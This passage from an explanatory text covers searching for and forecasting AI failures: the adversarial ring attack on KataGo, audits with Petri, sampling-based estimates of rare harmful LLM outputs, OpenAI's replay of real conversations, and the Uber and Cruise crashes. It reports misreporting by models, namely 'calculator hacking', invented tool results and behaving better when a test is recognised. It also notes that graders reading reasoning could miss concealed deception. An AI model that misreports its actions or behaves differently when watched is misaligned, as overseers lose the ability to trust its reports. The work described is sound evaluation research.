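| Humanoid, episodes to find a failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Humanoid, time | 77 hours | 6 minutes |

Training the predictor took another 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. A simpler search reran the starts that had caused falls during training. It needed about 10,000 episodes to find a failure in the median humanoid agent. It found none in one of the five agents, which had learned to handle all of those starts but still fell from others.

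Some searches alter the inputs that came closest to causing a failure, and others train an adversary that is rewarded when the system does badly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that such adversaries take a lot of computation to train, and presents MADRID, a method that needs no training and collects varied situations that the system handles badly.

A search guided by a badly chosen score finds useless failures. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a game in which two agents earn reward by collecting coins together. An adversary that only tried to lower the reward stopped collecting coins, so every partner scored zero and the experimenters learned nothing about them. When the adversary also had to act in a way that made sense for some partner, it found real weaknesses. The regret score for the mouse in the maze solved a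 similar problem.

### From a search to a failure rate

The share of failures in a search is far higher than in use, but testers can correct for this if they know how much the search favoured each input. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of input *x* in use and *q*(*x*) its probability in the search. If *c* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate after *n* runs is

(1/*n*) Σ *c*ᵢ · *p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ)

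Suppose that 1% of tracks have a hairpin bend, and that the car crashes on a tenth of those and never elsewhere. Random testing would produce about one crash in 1,000 runs, while a search that picks hairpins half the time would produce about 50. Because the search picks hairpins more often than they occur, each crash counts as only 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a crash, which gives the correct estimated crash rate of 0.1%.

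Uesato and colleagues used this correction to estimate failure rates to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence. For driving, they needed 750 runs, compared with 11,000 when runs were chosen at random. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 instead of 510,000.

The corrected estimate can be far too low when the predictor misses a danger. Suppose that another 1% of tracks are icy and the car always crashes on them, but the predictor predicts almost no risk on them, so the search picks one only once in 10,000 runs. The true failure rate is 1.1%, but a search of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of never trying an icy track, in which case the estimate will be about 0.1%. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and their method assumes that a finished agent fails in ways related to how its earlier versions failed.

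The testers also need to know *p*. The designers of a simulator know it because they wrote the program that generates the tracks, but nobody can specify the probability of each request that people will send to a chatbot.

### Rings of stones

Go is a board game in which players take turns placing stones and capture a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, became the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game. He had a two-stone head start.

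In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to the weights. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary won 97.3% of games against a version of KataGo searching deeply enough to play at a superhuman level. Yet the adversary plays badly enough that amateurs beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring.

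Human experts learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help, and the adversary also won some games against other leading Go programs without further training. This looks like a capability failure, because KataGo was trained to win and losing the ring of stones loses the game. It still plays to win but misjudges which stones are safe.

An earlier adversary exploited KataGo's tendency to pass too soon. The researchers stopped that attack with a hand-written rule that forbids passing while certain moves remain. Nobody has found a similarly simple rule to stop the attack that uses rings of stones.

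### Three attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of the program's training games from hand-written positions containing rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023 the new network was beating the original adversary in 94.1% of games, even without searching ahead. The training seemed to have worked, but the adversary was a fixed opponent whose strategy the network had trained on.

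In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new adversaries against later KataGo networks and tried two repairs of their own. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds, and KataGo played 18% of its games in each round against the latest adversary. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might judge a group's safety by a local rule that fails on large groups.

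In the table, "visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI.

| Repaired program | New adversary | Visits | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
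| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones to set up the capture of one in return, but a rule against repeating earlier positions made that recapture illegal. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network received an input marking the moves the rule forbids.

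The repairs made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Still, it used less than 5% as much computing as the program it beat, and the gift adversary used 6%.

The result for the transformer rules out convolution as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its mistake. More varied examples had greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun, but they did not produce a general fix in Go. After nine rounds of training against adversaries, KataGo could beat all of those adversaries, but it still lost when the group inside the ring differed slightly, in ways that hardly matter to a person.

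KataGo has since released its own transformer design. The analysis service AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports much stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. These improvements are in ordinary positions. Finding out whether the new networks withstand the ring attack requires training new adversaries against them.

### At the boundary of a rule

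A regular expression is a pattern that accepts some strings of text and rejects others, for example to check whether an entry looks like a phone number. Regular expressions suit this kind of experiment because a computer can compare one with a reference pattern on any string. In September 2026, Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy had Gemini 3 Flash Preview write patterns for 30 short descriptions (*Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*, 2026). They tested each pattern on 24 hidden strings, half of which it should accept. After each failed attempt, they showed the model up to four of the strings it had got wrong, and it tried again. Only five patterns passed on the first attempt, but all 30 had passed by the sixth.

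The experimenters then searched near the boundary of each rule. They made up to 320 new strings per round by taking words from the description and pieces of both patterns, then repeating, joining or slightly changing them. When the model's pattern and the reference gave different results, the experimenters showed the model up to four of those strings and gave it one chance to repair its pattern. After at most two rounds, seven of the 30 patterns still failed. The search found 80 counterexamples, with at most eight per task, so at least ten patterns must have failed at first.

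A typical mistake was to allow zero or more characters where the rule required at least one. The two versions differ only on strings that lack those characters, and a dozen sample strings can easily include none of these.

Two features of the design affect how to interpret the one-quarter figure. The model had seen some of the "hidden" strings as feedback, so a perfect score on them was weaker evidence than a perfect score on a true held-out test. Some of the reference patterns are also debatable. For the description "contains 'dog', a character, or a numeral", the model's first pattern accepted any text with "dog" in it, which is how most people would read "contains", but the repaired pattern accepted only "dog" by itself or a single character. Here the search may have found an ambiguity in the description rather than a mistake by the model.

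Searching for ambiguities in labelling instructions is useful too. *Co-DETECT* (2025) describes a tool that looks for texts that the instructions don't clearly cover, groups them and suggests a description of each group. Three people checked 41 of these texts and found that the suggested descriptions fitted 33. After one revision of the instructions, classification improved on all three datasets. On one, a score that runs from 0 to 1 rose from 0.03 to 0.33.

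### Automated audits of language models

For a chatbot, other language models usually generate the candidate inputs and do the scoring. Petri (Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is a tool that automatically holds conversations with a model and tries to bring out worrying behaviour. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) used Petri as one of three sources for its 904 test scenarios. The others were Bloom, which generates scenarios from a description of a behaviour, and scenarios written by hand from known incidents. People reviewed all the machine-made scenarios before including them.

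The scenarios cover 37 behaviours in six groups: honesty, safety, manipulation, resistance to attack, acceptance of human control, and scheming. Many last several turns. In some, a follow-up that increases the pressure is sent only if the model has begun to give way, so testing concentrates on cases where a failure looks likely. In one scenario, a user claims experience at a startup accelerator to get the model to withdraw a sound criticism of a business plan.

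Among the 24 models tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest pass rate (90.0%) and Mistral Large 3 had the lowest (42.8%). Every family of models was weak at resisting attacks. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during the test than in actual use.

Claude Opus 4.5 assigned the scores, which correlated at 0.84 with the average scores of human raters on a sample of 50 conversations. But the model and the raters rarely picked the same faults from the list for each scenario, with an agreement score of 0.11 out of 1. The audit is therefore better evidence of which models did badly than of what they did wrong.

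Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others, with self-preservation the main exception. This seems to conflict with the weak correlations that Jagadeesh and colleagues found between alignment evaluations. One possible explanation is that Petrova and Burden used the same judge and similar scenarios throughout, which could make results look more alike than separately designed tests would.

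They also published the 904 scenarios, so other people can check the work, but companies can train on them too. The Go repairs showed that a system can learn to resist a fixed set of attacks without learning to resist new ones, so later high scores on the same scenarios will be weaker evidence.

### Collections of hard cases

Experts can also search for failures. For *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026), clinicians collected 32 real patient cases, most in orthopaedics and nearly all with an X-ray or other image. Each case had to contain something the clinicians expected to mislead a system that relied on familiar patterns, such as an easily missed second fracture. Seven AI systems answered every case, and doctors compared the answers with what had happened to the patient. Of the 224 answers, 47 passed. No system passed more than eight cases, and all seven failed the same 11.

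To pass a multiple-choice question, a system had to read the image correctly and reason soundly, as well as choose the right option. In one case, the clinicians had written a patient history that conflicted with the image. All seven systems chose the right option, but three had misread the image, so the pass rate was 57% instead of 100%. A right answer can therefore hide bad reasoning, but seven answers to one case are too few to show how often this happens.

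Six scenarios appear twice, once with options and once without, so the set has only 26 distinct scenarios. In 16 of the 42 pairs of answers to these scenarios, the same system passed one version and failed the other. On nine of the 11 multiple-choice questions, most systems chose the same wrong option, which Sharma and colleagues take as a sign that a second system offers little independent check. But the design made this more likely, because several of the wrong options were answers systems had already given when they had no options. The study also didn't compare the systems with doctors answering the same questions, so the results don't show how hard the cases are for people. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading the failure rates as everyday error rates.

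*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar collection of requests for which a direct answer is the wrong response. The pilot, EdgeBench, has 91 invented prompts in which aims conflict, reasonable people disagree, or important information is missing. In one, a user wants an email announcing a product's "go-live" date, but the timeline has separate dates for technical access and public launch. A response counts as "edge-aware" if the model detects the problem and handles it suitably, here by asking which date the user means or leaving a placeholder.

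EdgeBench tested four models, all older than the current leaders. Of their 364 responses, 13.7% were edge-aware, or 27.2% including partial successes. The researchers outlined the prompts, had language models draft most of the text, and dropped some drafts that were too obvious. One AI judge scored each response against a description of the expected behaviour, and the researchers then reviewed the judges' reasons and the overall pattern of labels. ClinEdge could check answers against a patient's recovery, but EdgeBench relies on its makers' view of the right response, and more than a third of its prompts concern questions on which people legitimately disagree.

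Neither collection measures how common such cases are. If one request in 1,000 resembled the EdgeBench prompts, failing on 86% of them would affect about 0.09% of all requests, compared with 8.6% if one in ten did.

### When a search finds nothing

One game is enough to prove that KataGo can lose a ring. But the 97.3% figure comes from games against an opponent trained to beat it, and ordinary opponents may rarely build such a position. The failure can also become more common once it is public, because people can then produce it on purpose. Go players online have already found new versions of the ring.

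An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret. In rounds five, six and eight of the nine-round repair, the new adversary did poorly against KataGo, but the adversary from the last round later beat all three of those versions, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training, and that the three versions were no more robust than the final one. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and had stopped improving after 1,401 days of computing on a single graphics processor. Another adversary won 42% of games against the final version at 65,536 visits, so a team with only the 4% result might have wrongly thought that version safe at 4,096 visits or more.

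A search that finds nothing is more reassuring if it was likely to find a fault that exists. Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a system has some serious fault. If their search would find such a fault 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to 17%. If it would find the fault only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to 47%. Testers can estimate this detection rate by planting faults in a copy of the system and counting how many the search finds. But they can plant only faults they have thought of, and nobody would have known to plant the gift attack before someone had seen it. A search may be much worse at finding faults the testers have not thought of.

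## Forecasts of failure rates before release

Uesato and colleagues searched for failures of a simulated car, then corrected the results to estimate its failure rate. Doing the same for a chatbot requires knowing how often each request comes up in use. Even without that information, a company about to release a new model needs to estimate how often it will misbehave, and a test set of a few hundred or a few thousand prompts is too small for this when users send billions of requests a day.

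### The chance that one query goes wrong

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer a query safely a thousand times and harmfully the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that a given query produces some behaviour. A tester who asks once and gets a safe answer records a pass, whether the chance of a harmful answer is one in 20 or one in a billion. Measuring the elicitation probability distinguishes these cases.

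Testing a model on one answer per request can miss harmful answers that it gives only occasionally. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%, so the difference between the two models appeared only with repeated sampling.

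An automated judge scored all these answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one safe answer for 63% of requests. This judge probably made fewer errors than that, since it flagged nothing for 82% of the requests to another model, Olmo-3-7B, but its errors may still have inflated the figures.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues use the riskiest queries in a small test to forecast the riskiest query in a much larger number. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, which is roughly what the worst of *n* queries will have. They found that the largest values often follow the law

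−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* · *n*^(−*k*)

where *C* and *k* are constants fitted to the ten riskiest queries in the test. The idea comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assumed the one called the Gumbel pattern, which gives this law, and then checked it against data.

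In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability *Q* of 0.000001, and the worst in 1,000 has 0.0001. Ten times as many queries reduce −ln *Q* by a third, and under the law each further tenfold increase reduces the remaining value by a third.

| Queries | −ln *Q* | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 (measured) |
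| 10,000 | 6.1 | about 0.002 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | about 0.017 (forecast) |

The riskiest of 100,000 queries would produce a bad answer less than 2% of the time, but many others would be only slightly less risky. If users sent each query once, the chance of at least one bad answer would be roughly one in ten under the same law.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues took 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a language model write 100,000 queries for each, all designed to draw out the answer. For each query, they measured how likely several Claude models were to reply with one particular harmful sentence. They used the results from 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers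 of ten), so some forecasts were off by much more than a factor of ten.

The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, whereas an unbiased method would do so in half. Overestimating is safer, because an underestimate gives false reassurance. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries, underestimated the risk in 72% of cases.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a developer's standing instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average. They were off by 0.14 on questions where no instructions in the small test had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a forecast is most useful.

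These forecasts all assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't. They also assume that the riskiest queries in use follow the same smooth pattern as the riskiest in the test. Suppose that one query in 10,000 is of a type that always makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of missing that type. The fitted law in the example would then give 0.002 for the worst of 10,000 queries, though the true value is probably 1. Rules learned from examples can fail this abruptly, as the network did when a star moved to a new corner.

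### Making rare answers common

Testers can directly compute the probability that a model gives one fixed sentence, but the model can put the same harmful information in many ways. To estimate the chance that an answer is harmful, testers have to sample answers and judge them. If that chance is one in 10,000, a sample of 500 has a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer.

Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed. Testers make an altered copy of the model that often gives harmful answers, and sample from the copy. They then weight each harmful answer *x* by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Uesato and colleagues applied the same correction to tracks. If the original model answers harmfully once in 10,000 times and the copy does so one time in five, a sample of 500 from the copy will contain about 100 harmful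 answers, with an average weight of 0.0005.

Angell and colleagues made their copies by steering. They recorded a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, took the difference between the two averages, and added some of that difference to the model's activity as it wrote. To keep the copy close to the original, they could blend the two models' word probabilities or switch to the original after the first few words. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

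As with the search that neglected icy tracks, the estimate will probably be too low if the copy almost never uses one of the original's more likely phrasings of the harmful answer. Errors also compound in long answers, because the weight *p*/*q* is a product of one ratio for each token (a word or piece of a word). If each ratio is 5% too high, the weight of a 100-token answer is about 130 times its correct value.

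*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of very rare events by training a copy of the model to produce them more often, with a penalty for departing too far from the original. The method needs no examples of the event, but it does need a score that rises as the model gets closer to producing it. Most of the events tested were the appearance of a chosen token in a short text, because the researchers could calculate those probabilities accurately by another method. Measuring a one-in-a-billion event to within about 10% by plain sampling would take around 100 billion texts. With 128 samples from the trained copy of a small model, 95% of estimates for the rarest events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

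*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the original model instead of a copy. The model writes many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals. At each pause, a program groups the partial answers by signs of how they are likely to end, duplicates those in sparse groups and drops some in crowded ones. It adjusts their weights so that each group's total stays the same. If one partial answer in 100 is turning toxic, the program might replace it with 50 copies, each with a fiftieth of its weight.

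| Method | Events tested | Best reported gain over plain sampling | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Down to about 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times fewer samples | Model weights, examples of the behaviour |
| Yang and colleagues | Down to 1 in a billion | Over 800 times less computing, including training | Model weights, extra training, a guiding score |
| Liu and colleagues | About 1 in 80,000 in one test | About 2 times fewer samples | A score for partial answers, and preferably access to internal activity |

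The gains are not directly comparable, partly because plain sampling becomes less efficient as events become rarer. The method with the smallest gain, from Liu and colleagues, could also let a company reuse old samples when it revises its definition of harm. When they widened their definition of a toxic story after sampling, the true rate rose more than sixfold. Estimates from copies built for the old definition were then about 60% too low, while the three versions of their method that used the model's internal activity stayed within about 2% of the true rate.

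*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* studies a different source of randomness, in which the input is random and the model always outputs its most likely next token. In models with one to four layers, methods that searched for inputs that trigger the rare event often found none and gave an estimate of zero. Another method avoided zeros but overestimated, most of all for the rarest events. It performed best when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, but usually did worse than a less biased method when the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates equally. A company worried about a catastrophic harm might reasonably choose the method that overestimates.

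Even an exact elicitation probability applies to only one wording of a query. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the models' safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was less than one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording. To estimate the failure rate in use accurately, forecasters therefore also need a realistic sample of users' queries.

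### Replaying real conversations

AI companies already have a sample of real use in their records of conversations with earlier models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI uses these records to forecast a new model's behaviour. The team picks random messages from recent conversations, keeps each conversation up to that message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new kinds. After release, the team checks its forecasts by having the same grading model score the new model's real conversations.

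Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. They covered four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They fixed their final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release, because they had improved the method in the meantime, but before looking at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight.

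OpenAI's existing tests used difficult prompts from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared these tests with the replay in 13 cases where the real rate of a kind of forbidden content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). For example, when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. The replay predicted a fall, but the failure rate on the difficult prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%.

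There are only thirteen cases, and three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concerned extremism, where no model failed on any prompt and the tests therefore gave no direction. Without those three cases, the replay scores 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts score 7 out of 10.

The replay also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. But for GPT-5.4, the replay was no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The table shows rates for some of the categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

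| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. This somewhat supports using it, because large changes matter most to a company. But a team can't plan to rely on the replay only for those categories, because nobody knows before release which rates will change that much.

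The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser tool to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. This behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. The replay predicted that its rate would fall sharply in GPT-5.4, but the rate more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

Williams and colleagues looked for the source of such errors by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The conversations and the model were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference came from the replay set-up. The set-up accounted for most of the largest errors, and without its effect the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was that its software for generating replies differed from the real product's, and it has since corrected this difference. Forecasts for later models are needed to measure how much the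 correction helps.

### Sample size and auditing

With hand-written tests, somebody has to think of each kind of failure before writing prompts for it. A replay doesn't require this, because a random sample will contain every kind of conversation that is common enough. Coverage then depends on how many conversations OpenAI replays and whether its audit notices the failures among them. The company can replay more conversations by using more computing power instead of more of people's time.

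With 700,000 conversations, the rule of three gives a detection limit of about 0.0004% for a failure that never appeared. The audit's limit is higher because one strange reply among 700,000 is easy to overlook. Williams and colleagues assumed only that their audit would reveal any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, which put the limit at about 0.003%. A failure at that rate would appear about 20 times on average, and very rarely fewer than ten times.

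On this basis, they found no new kind of misbehaviour at a rate above 0.003% in GPT-5.4's real conversations. This result depends on the assumption about the audit, which has little evidence behind it. The audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. Testers could get more evidence by planting other failures among the replies and checking whether the audit finds them.

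OpenAI says it can measure the rate of a known behaviour only down to about one in 200,000 messages. The measurements also depend on graders that detect some kinds of deception by reading the model's written reasoning, and these graders would miss such deception if a future model reasoned less openly.

### Tests that do not look like tests

Models can easily recognise most tests, and may behave better in them as a result. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it whether each came from a test or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of ordinary tests as tests. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It often cited obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution".

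GPT-5.2's reasoning included thoughts about how someone might be checking or grading it in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones, but in 62% of tests for scheming and 76% of tests for cheating.

This is good evidence that replayed conversations look real to the model. However, the experiment replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations. In a forecast, an older model has written the earlier replies, and a new model might detect that their style differs from its own.

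Agents are harder to replay convincingly because they use tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files and websites that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The team instead had a second model simulate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the second model had no extra information, another model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the team gave the second model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool calls and read-only access to some services.

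### What outsiders can learn from public conversations

Only the company that runs a service has access to its private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll's study, described earlier, tested a public substitute called WildChat, whose makers gave people free access to ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. Across three GPT-5 models, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Forecasts based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

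The old conversations could trigger a failure in a new model even if they did not contain that failure. Sheahan and Carroll found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations about as often as in real use, although the models in the original conversations had never done it.

Outside researchers usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average forecast error for misaligned behaviour only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it made forecasts of concealed uncertainty much worse.

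The main weakness is that the errors were about 37 times as large on agentic kinds of failure. About two-thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a single greeting. Such conversations give a model little chance to misreport a long task or invent the result of a tool call. The real rates in the comparison also came from ChatGPT, where agentic work is much less common than in OpenAI's coding product, so the study does not show how large the errors would be for a product built around agents.

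Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from four companies by how often a judge found anything wrong with their WildChat replies. This ranking almost matched one from Petri, the automated auditing tool described earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 11 models in both. Petri is designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, so the match might mean that ordinary conversations reveal a model's tendency towards it. Sheahan and Carroll suggest, more cautiously, that common faults such as inventing facts largely determine both rankings. In that case, neither ranking provides much information about the rarest and most serious failures.

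### What old conversations do not contain

A replay can only include requests that people were already making. When a new model can do more or has a new tool, people start asking it for different things. The forecasts covered successive models with broadly similar uses, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that forecasts would stay accurate after a large change in what a model can do. People's requests also change while the model stays the same. In a typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' instructions may have caused some of that variation. Replaying only the most recent conversations should help with gradual change.

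Long interactions are a second gap, because the replay produces only one reply. At 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, a failure that occurred independently in each reply would affect about 7% of 200-reply tasks. But replies are not independent, since an agent's early mistake changes the files and messages it uses later. The agent in Tree Gridworld faced a shortage of trees only because it had become good at felling them. Similarly, a capable new model may create situations that are absent from its predecessor's records because the predecessor never reached them. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts were for ordinary chat.

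Replay is also unlikely to catch the rarest harms. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the riskier conversations and correcting for the imbalance, as importance sampling does. That could help detect rarer harms that existing conversations can trigger. It would not help with harms that depend on requests nobody could usefully make before the new model existed, because the records contain no such conversations.

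## Failures recorded in deployed systems

Serious failures after release are often documented in detail, because investigators obtain a car's logs, a regulator requires a filing, or the company publishes its own account. These documents are usually good evidence of what the system did but weaker evidence of why, since they seldom describe the training data or the tests done before release.

### Five seconds in Tempe

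On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An automated system was driving, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's logs.

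| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
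| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it usually treated the object as stationary until it had collected new ones. Once an object had been labelled a vehicle or bicycle for long enough, the software assumed it would keep to its lane. The software could predict that someone would cross the road away from a crosswalk only if it kept labelling them a pedestrian, and it never labelled her one. The NTSB wrote that "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

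The software identified the danger too late for the car to stop. It could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, which stops a car travelling at 44 mph in about 28 metres. Rough calculations from the logged speeds put the car 110 metres from the point of impact when it first detected the pedestrian, and 22 metres away when it identified the danger. The software then held off braking for another second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. It was also designed not to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

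This was a capability failure, because the system aimed to avoid obstacles but could not predict where this one was going. Machine learning was only part of the cause. The unstable labels presumably came from a learned classifier, but engineers chose to have the software discard the old positions and delay braking. The input wasn't very unusual. People often cross roads away from crosswalks, and Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Those drives tested the software only on whatever happened to be in the road, and by the rule of three, even 50,000 drives without a failure could not rule out a failure rate of one in 17,000.

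Most of Uber's changes would also help with objects nobody has thought of. The revised software kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and it braked hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. Uber also stopped disabling Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking prevented the crash in 17 of 20 variations. Uber put a second operator back in each car. The operator in Tempe had been streaming a television show, and the NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its impact.

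### A collision mistaken for another kind

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Cruise said in its recall report that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact and had therefore tried to move out of traffic. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, found that the woman's feet and lower legs were still in view of one camera, but that the software did not classify or track them.

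This was a failure of capability. The car misjudged which kind of collision it had been in and did not recognise that someone was underneath it. It then pulled over, which is reasonable after a minor side impact. From outside, this can look like competent pursuit of the wrong aim, because the car carried out a difficult manoeuvre that it should never have begun.

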